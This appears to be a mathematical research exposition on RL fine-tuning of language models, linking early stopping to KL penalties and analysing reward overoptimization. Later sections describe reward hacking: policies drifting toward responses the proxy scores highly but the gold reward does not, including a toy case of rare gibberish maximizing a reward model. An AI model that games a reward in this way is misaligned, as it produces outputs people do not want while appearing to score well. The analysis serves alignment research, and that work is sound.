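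With a constant gradient, finite steps give the same result, because a sum replaces the integral. The general algorithm is mirror descent, which adds $\eta$ times the gradient to $\nabla\phi(x)$ (or subtracts it when minimizing a loss) and then converts back to $x$. When $\phi$ is the negative entropy, mirror descent becomes exponentiated gradient, which in the bandit is the same update as natural policy gradient. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* that early-stopped exponentiated gradient and KL regularization follow identical paths when the loss is linear.

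The argument also holds for penalties other than KL, as long as the algorithm and the penalty use the same $\phi$. In the three-response example, with starting probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2), gradient ascent on the probabilities themselves moves them in the direction (−1, 0, 1). This differs from the ordinary policy gradient, which works on the logits. After a duration of 0.25 the policy is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), which is the optimum for a penalty of 4 times half the squared distance from the starting probabilities. The policy with the same expected reward on the tilting path is (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). Early stopping matches a penalty exactly in both cases, but the two penalties lead to different policies.

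Qian and Qian (2019), in *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses*, study whether every early-stopped run corresponds to some penalty. For general convex losses, they give a geometric condition that a path must meet if it consists of the optima for a convex penalty. When the objective is linear, almost any smooth path along which the reward keeps rising consists of the optima for some convex penalty. One such penalty is the sum of a term that grows with the distance from the path among policies of equal reward and a steep enough convex function of the reward. Knowing that a training run is equivalent to using *some* penalty therefore tells us very little about the run. The equivalence theorem is informative because it identifies the penalty as KL and gives its coefficient.

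### Least squares, where the match is approximate

In least-squares regression, the gradient changes during training. The model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero and stops early has a similar effect. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace this idea to work on inverse problems in the 1970s and on neural networks in the 1980s.

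Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Least-squares regression splits into independent directions, the eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$, where $X$ is the matrix of features and $n$ is the number of observations. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a direction measures how much the features vary along it. At time $t$, gradient flow has reached a fraction $1-e^{-t\lambda}$ of the unpenalized solution in that direction, while ridge regression with penalty $1/t$ keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+1/t)$.

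| $t\lambda$ | Gradient flow at time $t$ | Ridge with penalty $1/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

When $t\lambda$ is small, the gradient has barely changed and the two methods nearly agree. At $t\lambda=1$, gradient flow has covered 63% of the distance and ridge only 50%. They differ because the gradient shrinks as the error shrinks. Gradient flow adds up all the gradients along its path, including the large early ones, whereas the ridge solution equals $t$ times the smaller gradient at that solution.

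A different ridge penalty does not solve the problem. To keep the same fraction as gradient flow in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, ridge would need the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{e^{t\lambda}-1}.$$

At $t=1$, the formula gives a penalty of 0.58 for a direction with $\lambda=1$ and 0.95 for one with $\lambda=0.1$. Ridge regression applies the same penalty to every direction, so it cannot match both. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow exactly solves a penalized problem in which each direction has its own penalty, given by this formula. But these penalties depend on the data, and their relative sizes change during the run.

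If every direction has the same eigenvalue, the two methods follow the same path, a straight line from zero to the unpenalized solution, but the ridge penalty that matches time $t$ differs from $1/t$. With $\lambda=1$ and $t=1$, the matching penalty is 0.58, while $1/t$ is 1.

Ali and colleagues bound how much these differences affect risk, the expected squared error of the estimated weights. They prove that the risk of gradient flow at time $t$ is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge with penalty $1/t$. If both methods use their best settings and we average the risk over randomly drawn true weights, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

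Their simulations show closer agreement. With 500 observations and 1,000 features, the ratio never exceeded 1.22 when they paired $t$ with the penalty $1/t$, and never exceeded 1.005 when they instead compared estimates of the same size. So most of the discrepancy came from converting time into a penalty, and very little from differences between the solutions along the two paths. They had no theory for why matching by size works so much better.

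The conversion also depends on the algorithm. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) studies gradient flow with momentum, in which the current velocity carries over from earlier gradients, and pairs time $t$ with a ridge penalty of $2/t^2$ instead of $1/t$. The bound on the risk ratio then falls from 1.69 to 1.54, and with both methods at their best settings the ratio is at most 1.035. At $t=10$ the penalty is 0.02 with momentum and 0.1 without, so someone who knew only how long a run had lasted could get the penalty wrong by a factor of five.

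Since the paths differ, one method can also perform better than the other. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) finds that early-stopped gradient descent dominates ridge regression. Its risk is always within a constant factor of ridge's, while on some problems ridge is worse by a power of the sample size, even with the best possible penalty. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) concludes that the best explicit penalty can be nearly statistically efficient where the best early stopping cannot. I think these results are compatible, because constant factors matter for the second but not for the first. In the exact bandit, neither method can have such an advantage, because both offer the same set of policies.

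For other losses we mostly have bounds. Paik and colleagues prove one for mirror descent on any smooth convex loss $f$, provided the steps are small enough. For every comparison point $z$,

$$f(\theta_T)-f(z)\le\frac{1}{\eta T}\bigl(D_\phi(z,\theta_0)-D_\phi(z,\theta_T)\bigr).$$

The run's duration appears in this inequality where a penalty's coefficient would. The inequality implies that the penalized loss of the stopped run lies between two optimal values. For gradient descent, the penalties in the lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of 4. For exponentiated gradient over $d$ options, the factor is $2d+2$, which is useless if $d$ is the number of possible responses to a prompt. In another version of the result, the factor grows only with $\log d$, but the run must start at the uniform distribution and have moved some distance from it. In experiments, early stopping and the penalty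 agreed much more closely than the bounds require.

Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini (2026) point out in *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* that earlier results comparing the two paths directly need either a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction, or the ordinary squared distance. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so results for strongly convex losses don't apply to it. Because its gradient is therefore constant, the bandit theorem is both easier to prove and stronger than those results.

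Even so, *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2020) gives a good reason to prefer early stopping when it works. Each further gradient step yields a new model, whereas each new penalty requires solving another optimization problem. The paper also shows how much the choice of $\phi$ can matter. In a simulated regression where only 10 of 100 features had any effect, mirror descent with a $\phi$ suited to sparse problems reached a minimum excess risk nearly ten times lower than plain gradient descent did.

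### From whole responses to tokens

Suppose a model writes token by token, starting with *a* or *b*. After *b* the response ends, and after *a* the model writes *c* or *d*. Each option initially has a 50% chance, so the responses *ac*, *ad* and *b* have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5.

Let $p$ be the probability of starting with *a* and $q$ the probability of *c* after *a*. Expected reward is

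$$pq+0.5(1-p).$$

The derivative of expected reward with respect to $p$ is $q-0.5$. At the start this is zero, because *a* leads to an average reward of 0.5, the same as *b*. As the model learns to write *c* after *a*, the average reward for starting with *a* rises. The gradient for the first token therefore changes during the run, even though the rewards don't. Expected reward is still linear in the response probabilities, since it equals $\pi(ac)+0.5\,\pi(b)$.

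Müller and Cayci handle the same difficulty in a more general setting, the discounted Markov decision process. The policy chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to another state, possibly at random. A reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is below one. Their theorem says that natural policy gradient in continuous time, starting from $\pi_0$, is at time $t$ at the policy that maximizes

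$$R(\pi)-\frac1t\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\bigr).$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward and $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. The penalty for changing the policy in a state grows with how often the policy itself visits that state. The theorem assumes that every state has a nonzero probability of being visited.

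The proof replaces the policy with the frequency of each combination of state and action. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies because each is multiplied by a fixed reward. The possible frequencies form a polytope because the only constraints are linear equations that balance arrivals in each state against departures from it. The weighted KL divergence is a Bregman divergence when written in terms of the frequencies. It is not one between policies, and Müller and Cayci give an example with two states in which it is not even convex. In terms of the frequencies, natural policy gradient becomes the flow corresponding to this divergence, and the central path property applies.

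The theorem extends to other convex regularizers, as long as the gradient measures its steps with the same regularizer that the penalty uses. The bandit case also requires this match.

For text generation there is a more direct derivation, because the next state is just the old text with one more token added, and responses have a maximum length. Let $V(h)$ be the expected reward of the finished response when the model has written the prefix $h$ and continues with its current policy. The advantage of writing token $a$ next is

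$$A(h,a)=V(ha)-V(h).$$

Add these up over the tokens of a response $y$. Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the last and the first, so

$$\sum_k A(y_{<k},y_k)=r(y)-\bar r.$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the response before token $k$. The sum is the whole response's advantage in the bandit.

Now suppose that every prefix has its own logits, a premise that real language models don't meet. The ordinary gradient for the logit of token $a$ after prefix $h$ is $d^\pi(h)\,\pi(a|h)\,A(h,a)$, where $d^\pi(h)$ is the probability that the policy writes $h$. The same factor $d^\pi(h)$ multiplies that prefix's block of the Fisher matrix. It cancels, just as the frequency of a prompt did in the bandit with many prompts, and the natural gradient is simply the advantage. In continuous time, the advantages at a prefix already average to zero under the policy, so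 no further normalization is needed:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(a|h)=A_t(h,a).$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Adding their rates of change gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y)=r(y)-\bar r_t.$$

The token-level advantages change during the run, but their sum over a response changes only through $\bar r_t$, which is the same for every response and so affects only the normalization. Integrating over time gives $\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, the exponential tilt of strength $t$.

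The penalty also carries over. Writing the log-ratio of a response as a sum over its tokens and averaging over the policy gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_h d^\pi(h)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|h)\bigr).$$

This is the same weighted divergence as in the theorem, without the discounting. In the example, the optimum for $\beta=1$ generates *a* with probability 0.530 and then *c* with probability 0.731. The first choice contributes 0.002 to the divergence. The second has a divergence of 0.111, which is weighted by 0.530, the probability that *a* came first. The total is 0.061, the same as the divergence between the two distributions over whole responses.

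When a model searches the web halfway through its response, its transitions are no longer deterministic. Part of its reward then depends on what the search returns, so the advantages of its own tokens do not add up to $r(y)-\bar r$. Tilting whole histories by their reward would also require making favorable search results more likely, which the model cannot do. Müller and Cayci's theorem still covers random transitions, so the continuous-time run still follows the KL-regularized optima, but those optima are no longer simple tilts of whole histories.

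### Finite steps leave the path

In the bandit, one large step reaches the same policy as many small ones. At the token level it does not. The update multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\eta A(h,a)}$ and divides by a normalizer for that prefix,

$$Z(h)=\sum_a\pi(a|h)\,e^{\eta A(h,a)}.$$

In the example, a single step of size 1 leaves both first tokens at 50%, because each has an advantage of zero. After *a*, the advantages of *c* and *d* are 0.5 and −0.5, so the step raises the probability of *c* to 0.731. The result differs from the tilt of strength 1, and smaller steps with the same total duration reduce the difference.

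| Run | *ac* | *ad* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of size 1 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.500 |
| Ten steps of size 0.1 | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.473 |
| 100 steps of size 0.01 | 0.387 | 0.142 | 0.470 |
| Exact tilt of strength 1 | 0.387 | 0.143 | 0.470 |

The large step fails because it updates both tokens at once. The value of *a* used in that step is based on the model choosing *c* only half the time, although the same step makes *c* much more likely. With ten steps, the later updates to the first token use values that reflect the improved second token. By the tenth step, the model chooses *c* after *a* about 71% of the time, and *a* has become worth more than *b*.

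We can trace the error to the normalizers. After one step,

$$\pi_1(y)=\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta(r(y)-\bar r)}\prod_k\frac1{Z(y_{<k})}.$$

In the bandit, all responses share one normalizer. When responses are built token by token, each response's probability is divided by the normalizers of the prefixes it passes through. The normalizer is 1 at the start and $\tfrac12(e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5})\approx1.128$ after *a*. Both *ac* and *ad* pass through *a*, but *b* does not, so the step leaves the odds of *ac* against *b* too low by a factor of 1.128 but gets the odds of *ac* against *ad* exactly right.

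With ten steps, the normalizers after *a* multiply to only about 1.012. For small steps,

$$\log Z(h)\approx\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(A(h,a)\bigr),$$

where the variance is over the policy's next token. Cutting the step size by a factor of ten makes this about 100 times smaller at each step. Since the run then needs ten times as many steps, the total error falls by a factor of about ten.

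The policies in the first two rows are off the tilting path, not just at the wrong point on it. For a policy on the path, a plot of the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ against the reward is a straight line. After the single large step, the slope is 1.24 between *ad* and *b* but 0.76 between *b* and *ac*. After ten steps, the slopes are 1.02 and 0.98. So generally no $\beta$ matches a finite token-level run exactly, although a value close to 1 describes the ten-step run well.

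In this example, even the large step loses very little reward. Its expected reward is 0.6155, compared with 0.6172 for the best policy with the same KL divergence. The large step may be acceptable to someone who only wants a good trade-off between reward and divergence, but it is a problem for someone who wants to infer the exact policy from $\eta T$.

One might expect the error to grow with the length of the response, as a long response passes through hundreds of normalizers. On average it does not. The advantages of successive tokens are uncorrelated under the policy, because each averages to zero given the text before it. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the total reward, and the average of $\sum_k\log Z(y_{<k})$ in one small step is about

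$$\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r),$$

whether the response has two tokens or two thousand. Some responses can still have much larger normalizers than others, and those differences push the policy off the path. If the sum happened to be the same for every response, the normalizers would cancel and the tilt would be exact. What we mainly need is a step size that is small relative to the spread of the rewards.

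A different token-level update avoids the error altogether. Instead of the expected reward after a prefix, use

$$V_\eta(h)=\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[e^{\eta r(y)}\,\big|\,h\bigr],$$

and multiply each token's probability by $e^{\eta V_\eta(ha)}$ before normalizing. In the example with $\eta=1$, the prefix *a* gets a value of 0.62 instead of 0.5, and *b* keeps 0.5. The model then writes *a* with probability 0.530 after a single step, exactly as the tilt requires. The extra 0.12 accounts for the fact that the model will also become better at choosing the second token. With large steps this average is hard to estimate from samples, because a few responses with very high rewards can dominate it. With small steps it is close to the ordinary expected reward, and then the usual update is already accurate.

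## Reward, divergence and the best time to stop

On the tilting path, a single function determines both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference. It is the logarithm of the normalizing constant,

$$\Lambda(s)=\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[e^{s\,r(y)}\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the tilt. In an exact unpenalized run, $s$ equals the training duration $\eta T$. The derivatives of $\Lambda$ give the reward that further training gains and the divergence it costs. A similar calculation with the gold reward, the score that people actually care about, gives a condition for the best time to stop.

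### What each further step buys

Write $\pi_s$ for the exponential tilt of strength $s$. The first derivative of $\Lambda$ is the expected reward of this policy:

$$\Lambda'(s)=\frac{\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,r(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}}{\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}}=\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[r].$$

Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under $\pi_s$, so

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_s(r).$$

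The expected reward therefore keeps rising as long as the policy gives responses with different rewards. In the three-response example, with starting probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2), the reward's variance is 0.45 at the start, 0.62 at $s=1$ and only 0.02 at $s=5$. By then the policy has almost stopped giving A, and further training mostly replaces B with C. The expected reward falls short of its maximum of 2 by about $3e^{-s}$. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci) proves that the shortfall also shrinks exponentially in problems with many states.

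For the divergence, note that $\log(\pi_s(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))=s\,r(y)-\Lambda(s)$. Averaging over $\pi_s$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=s\,\Lambda'(s)-\Lambda(s),$$

and the derivative of this is $s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(r)$. Dividing one rate by the other,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[r]}{d\,\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1s=\beta.$$

So $\beta$ is the rate at which reward increases with KL. At $s=0.1$, a small increase in KL adds ten times that amount to the reward, while at $s=5$ it adds only a fifth of that amount. A penalized run converges where the reward gained from a little more divergence equals the added penalty.

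The exchange rate also explains why it makes sense to tilt every prompt by the same $s$. If two prompts had different tilts, moving some divergence from the one with the larger $s$ to the one with the smaller $s$ would raise the average reward without changing the average KL. Prompts with the same $s$ can still have very different divergences. For example, a prompt whose responses all have the same reward stays at zero divergence.

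### The best reward at a given divergence

To prove that no other policy gets more proxy reward from the same KL, we can reuse the identity that gave the KL-regularized optimum. With $s=1/\beta$ it becomes, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-s\,\mathbb E_\pi[r]+\Lambda(s).$$

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses the same identity. The left side is never negative, so for $s>0$

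$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\Lambda(s)}{s}.$$

The two sides are equal for $\pi_s$ itself. Any other policy whose KL is no larger than that of $\pi_s$ therefore has lower expected reward.

In the example, the tilt of strength 1 has a KL of 0.30 and an expected reward of 1.06. A policy that answers C outright 32% of the time and otherwise follows the starting policy also has a KL of about 0.30, but its expected reward is 0.99.

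In the other order, the divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_s)=\Lambda(s)-s\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$. Adding the two divergences cancels $\Lambda(s)$ and leaves a formula that Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove for the exact gain in reward:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\frac1s\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_s)\Bigr].$$

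They also show how to estimate the whole reward–KL curve before training, by sampling responses from the reference model and weighting each one by $e^{s\,r(y)}$. Real runs can be compared against this curve, and in their tests PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. The estimate gets worse as $s$ grows, because a few high-scoring samples get nearly all the weight.

### The square-root law

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the reward under the reference policy. For small $s$, $\Lambda(s)\approx\mu s+\tfrac12\sigma^2s^2$, and substituting this into the formulas above gives

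$$\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[r]-\mu\approx s\sigma^2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\approx\tfrac12s^2\sigma^2.$$

Eliminating $s$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[r]-\mu\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes four times the divergence. At $s=0.1$ the reward in the example has risen by 0.046, which matches the law's prediction from the KL. At $s=1$ the law predicts a gain of 0.52, but the true gain is 0.56. The prediction is too low here because the best response is rare, so the rewards have a longer tail above the mean than below it.

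If the reward has a Gaussian distribution under the reference policy, both approximations are exact at every $s$. Tilting a Gaussian moves its mean by $s\sigma^2$ and leaves its variance unchanged, so the expected reward grows without limit as $s$ increases. With a finite set of responses, the reward can't be exactly Gaussian and the gain must eventually level off. In the example, the gain can't exceed 1.5.

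*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a square-root upper bound on the gain for any reward with sub-Gaussian tails. Such a reward satisfies $\Lambda(s)\le\mu s+\tfrac12\sigma^2s^2$ for some $\sigma$, which may be larger than the standard deviation. Combined with the inequality in the optimality proof, this implies that any policy gains at most $\mathrm{KL}/s+\tfrac12s\sigma^2$ for every positive $s$. Setting $s=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$ gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

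The exact formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues present as disproving the square-root scaling rules it out only as a universal law. For small $s$, the two divergences in the formula are both about $\tfrac12s^2\sigma^2$, and the formula reduces to the square-root law.

### Rewards that only pass or fail

When a program checks whether an answer is correct, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Tilting multiplies the weight of every passing response by $e^s$. If the success rate starts at $p_0$, then after a tilt of strength $s$ it is $p$, where

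$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+s.$$

The log-odds of success rise by exactly $s$. At $s=2$, a success rate of 20% becomes about 65%, since the odds go from 0.25 to $0.25\,e^2\approx1.85$. A prompt that starts at 1% reaches only about 7%, and one that starts at 90% reaches 98.5%. The success rate $p$ grows at a rate of $p(1-p)$ per unit of $s$, so it grows fastest at 50%.

Passing responses keep their proportions relative to one another, and so do failing ones. The KL divergence of the policy is therefore just the divergence between two success rates:

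$$p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

For the prompt that goes from 20% to 65%, the KL divergence is 0.47. It can't exceed $\log(1/p_0)$, here 1.61, so a KL budget above that doesn't limit how far training can push this prompt.

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, use this path to study reasoning models. They follow natural gradient ascent in continuous time with a KL penalty, for which the tilt strength at time $t$ is $(1-e^{-\beta t})/\beta$. This is the limit of the geometric series for a penalized run as the steps become very small. They then ask how far the policy still is from the optimum $\pi^*$ at which it will converge. If the optimum has success rate $p^*$ and the current policy has success rate $p$,

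$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_s)=p^*\log\frac{p^*}{p}+(1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-p}.$$

Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and the success rate on a prompt starts at 20%. The run converges to a tilt of strength 2 and a success rate of 65%. At time 1.39 it has covered half of that tilt, the success rate is 40%, and the remaining divergence is 0.12. We can calculate that divergence from the 40% and 65% success rates, without comparing the probabilities of individual responses.

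Tan and Hong also try to explain an observed relation between a model's accuracy and its entropy. This explanation is much less rigorous, because it uses several first-order approximations and assumes that the optimum has an accuracy of 1, which is impossible for any positive $\beta$ unless the model already succeeds every time.

### When the gold reward peaks

Training follows the proxy reward $r$, but we can track the gold reward $g$ along the same path. A small increase in $s$ changes each probability by $\pi_s(y)\bigl(r(y)-\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[r]\bigr)$ per unit of $s$. Multiplying by $g(y)$ and summing gives

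$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_s(g,r).$$

Further training raises the gold reward as long as the proxy and gold scores have positive covariance across the policy's current responses. At a peak of the gold reward, this covariance is zero. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for a method that samples several responses and picks one at random, favouring high proxy scores. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which the gold reward declines.

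If the gold reward is highest at $s^*$, the exact run should stop when $\eta T=s^*$, and a penalized run should use $\beta=1/s^*$ and train to convergence. By the equivalence theorem, both runs produce the same policy, so tuning the stopping time and tuning the penalty search the same set of policies.

Suppose that in the example A is wrong, B is correct, and C is a longer answer that is only half right but gets the highest score from the reward model. The gold rewards are (0, 1, 0.5), while the proxy rewards are still (0, 1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the run goes as follows.

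| Steps | KL | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.55 | 0.136 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.60 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 0.56 | −0.042 |
| 50 | 2.18 | 1.98 | 0.51 | −0.009 |

At first the policy mainly lowers the probability of A, which is the worst response by either measure. Once A is rare, the policy mainly shifts probability from B to C, which raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. Setting the covariance to zero gives $s^*=\log6\approx1.79$, where the policy is exactly (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The matching coefficient is $\beta\approx0.56$.

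Errors in the proxy don't always cause a decline. Write $r=g+x$ and suppose the error $x$ is independent of the gold reward under the reference policy. The factor $e^{s(g+x)}$ splits into $e^{sg}$ and $e^{sx}$, so the two remain independent after tilting, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}_s(g,r)=\mathrm{Var}_s(g)\ge0.$$

The gold reward then never falls, however large the errors, although large errors can make it rise very slowly. Overoptimization requires an error that is negatively correlated with the gold reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the proxy as $\alpha g+(1-\alpha)h$, where $h$ is spurious. The covariance is then $\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_s(g)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Cov}_s(g,h)$, which is negative when the spurious part falls steeply enough as the gold reward rises.

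The gold reward can have more than one turning point, so the theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues, which allows at most one for any gold reward, is too strong. For example, if four responses in increasing order of proxy score have gold rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and each is rarer than the one before by a rapidly growing factor, the policy concentrates on them one after another, and its gold reward rises, falls and rises again. The policy's gold reward does have a single peak if the average gold reward of responses with the same proxy score has a single peak as that score increases. Otherwise, someone who stops at the first decline could miss a better policy later.

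### Steps, divergence or a held-out score

In the exact model, both the number of steps and the KL divergence increase steadily with $s$, so either a limit of 18 steps or a KL budget of 0.90 would stop the example at its best policy. If the developers double every proxy reward, 18 steps give twice the tilt and the gold reward drops to 0.54. But a KL budget of 0.90 ends the run after nine steps, at the same policy as before.

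This makes a KL budget the safer choice when the scale of the reward is uncertain, but it doesn't determine what the budget should be. The value 0.90 came from the gold rewards, and a reward model with different errors would need a different budget.

Checking the gold reward during training addresses the problem directly. In practice, the gold scores might come from expert reviewers or from a model too expensive to run at every step, and they are noisy. In the example, the gold reward stays within 0.02 of its peak between 14 and 24 steps. Individual gold scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 at the peak, so an average of 100 has a standard error of 0.03. Noise could therefore easily lead the check to the wrong step in that range, but the gold reward there would be at most 0.02 below its peak.

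Developers could in principle find the stopping point before training, using samples from the reference policy scored by both the proxy and the gold reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues express the change in gold reward as a covariance under that policy, which such samples can estimate. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses these pairs of scores to solve for the hacking threshold. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. Choosing the selection strength well raised the expected gold reward by about 10% over keeping the best-scoring of 50 or more samples. With some of the reward models they trained, the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and the best choice was the reference model itself.

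Reference samples are much less useful when the harmful responses are rare. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a model in which the reference gives bad responses with total probability $\varepsilon$, and the proxy scores them higher than good ones by a margin $\gamma$. The bad responses become the majority once

$$s>\frac1\gamma\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

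With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=1$, this happens at $s\approx6.9$. A sample of 100 reference responses has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones, so the proxy would look fine. But at $s=4$ about 5% of the policy's responses are bad, and 100 fresh samples would probably reveal several. Repeated checks on the current policy are therefore more useful than one large check at the start. Dandapanthula and colleagues use labels to repair the proxy rather than to stop the run, but face the same difficulty. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, labels on reference samples did not fix the problem, but labels on samples chosen to cover the policies that training might reach reduced it.

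### Very rare responses with very high scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can fail badly when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They prove that some policies then have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

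The construction makes rewards above $t$ occur with probability $c/t$ and leaves everything else in proportion. This adds at least about $c$ to the expected reward. The cost is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}.$$

Suppose $P(r>t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=1$. At $t=1{,}000$ the policy gains 1.5 in proxy reward with a KL of 0.013. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$ it gains just as much with a KL of 0.00003. It then differs from the reference in only one in a million responses, so its gold reward hardly changes, provided that the gold reward has a light tail. If the proxy reward instead has an exponential tail, $P(r>t)=e^{-t}$, the logarithm grows about as fast as $t$, and the KL stays close to 1 no matter how large $t$ is.

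If the reward has a heavy tail, $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{sr}]$ is infinite for every positive $s$, so the tilted policy can't be normalized and the tilting path doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible responses, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The path is then well defined, but the policy can still change sharply along it.

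Suppose the reference model writes a certain string of gibberish once in a million times, and the reward model gives it 100 and everything else 0. With a step size of 0.1, the exact run produces the gibberish 2% of the time after one step and 99.8% after two. The KL divergence jumps from 0.19 to 13.8, and neither a step limit nor a KL check after each step can stop the run in between. Smaller steps or a bounded reward would help. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds of the gibberish grow by at most a factor of $e^s$, so the tilt $s$ must reach at least 13.8 before gibberish makes up half of the responses. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding a reward can also do harm. For example, clipped rewards give a stock-trading agent no incentive to limit the size of its largest losses.

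They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out one that would raise the reward more. Since overoptimization occurs in practice, they suspect that the errors of reward models depend on the gold reward, which is enough to make the gold reward decline even with light tails.

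Later work proposes a different penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

It approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ goes to 1, but for larger $\alpha$ it increases much more when a rare response becomes common. For a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones, they prove that bounding this divergence also bounds the gain in proxy reward.

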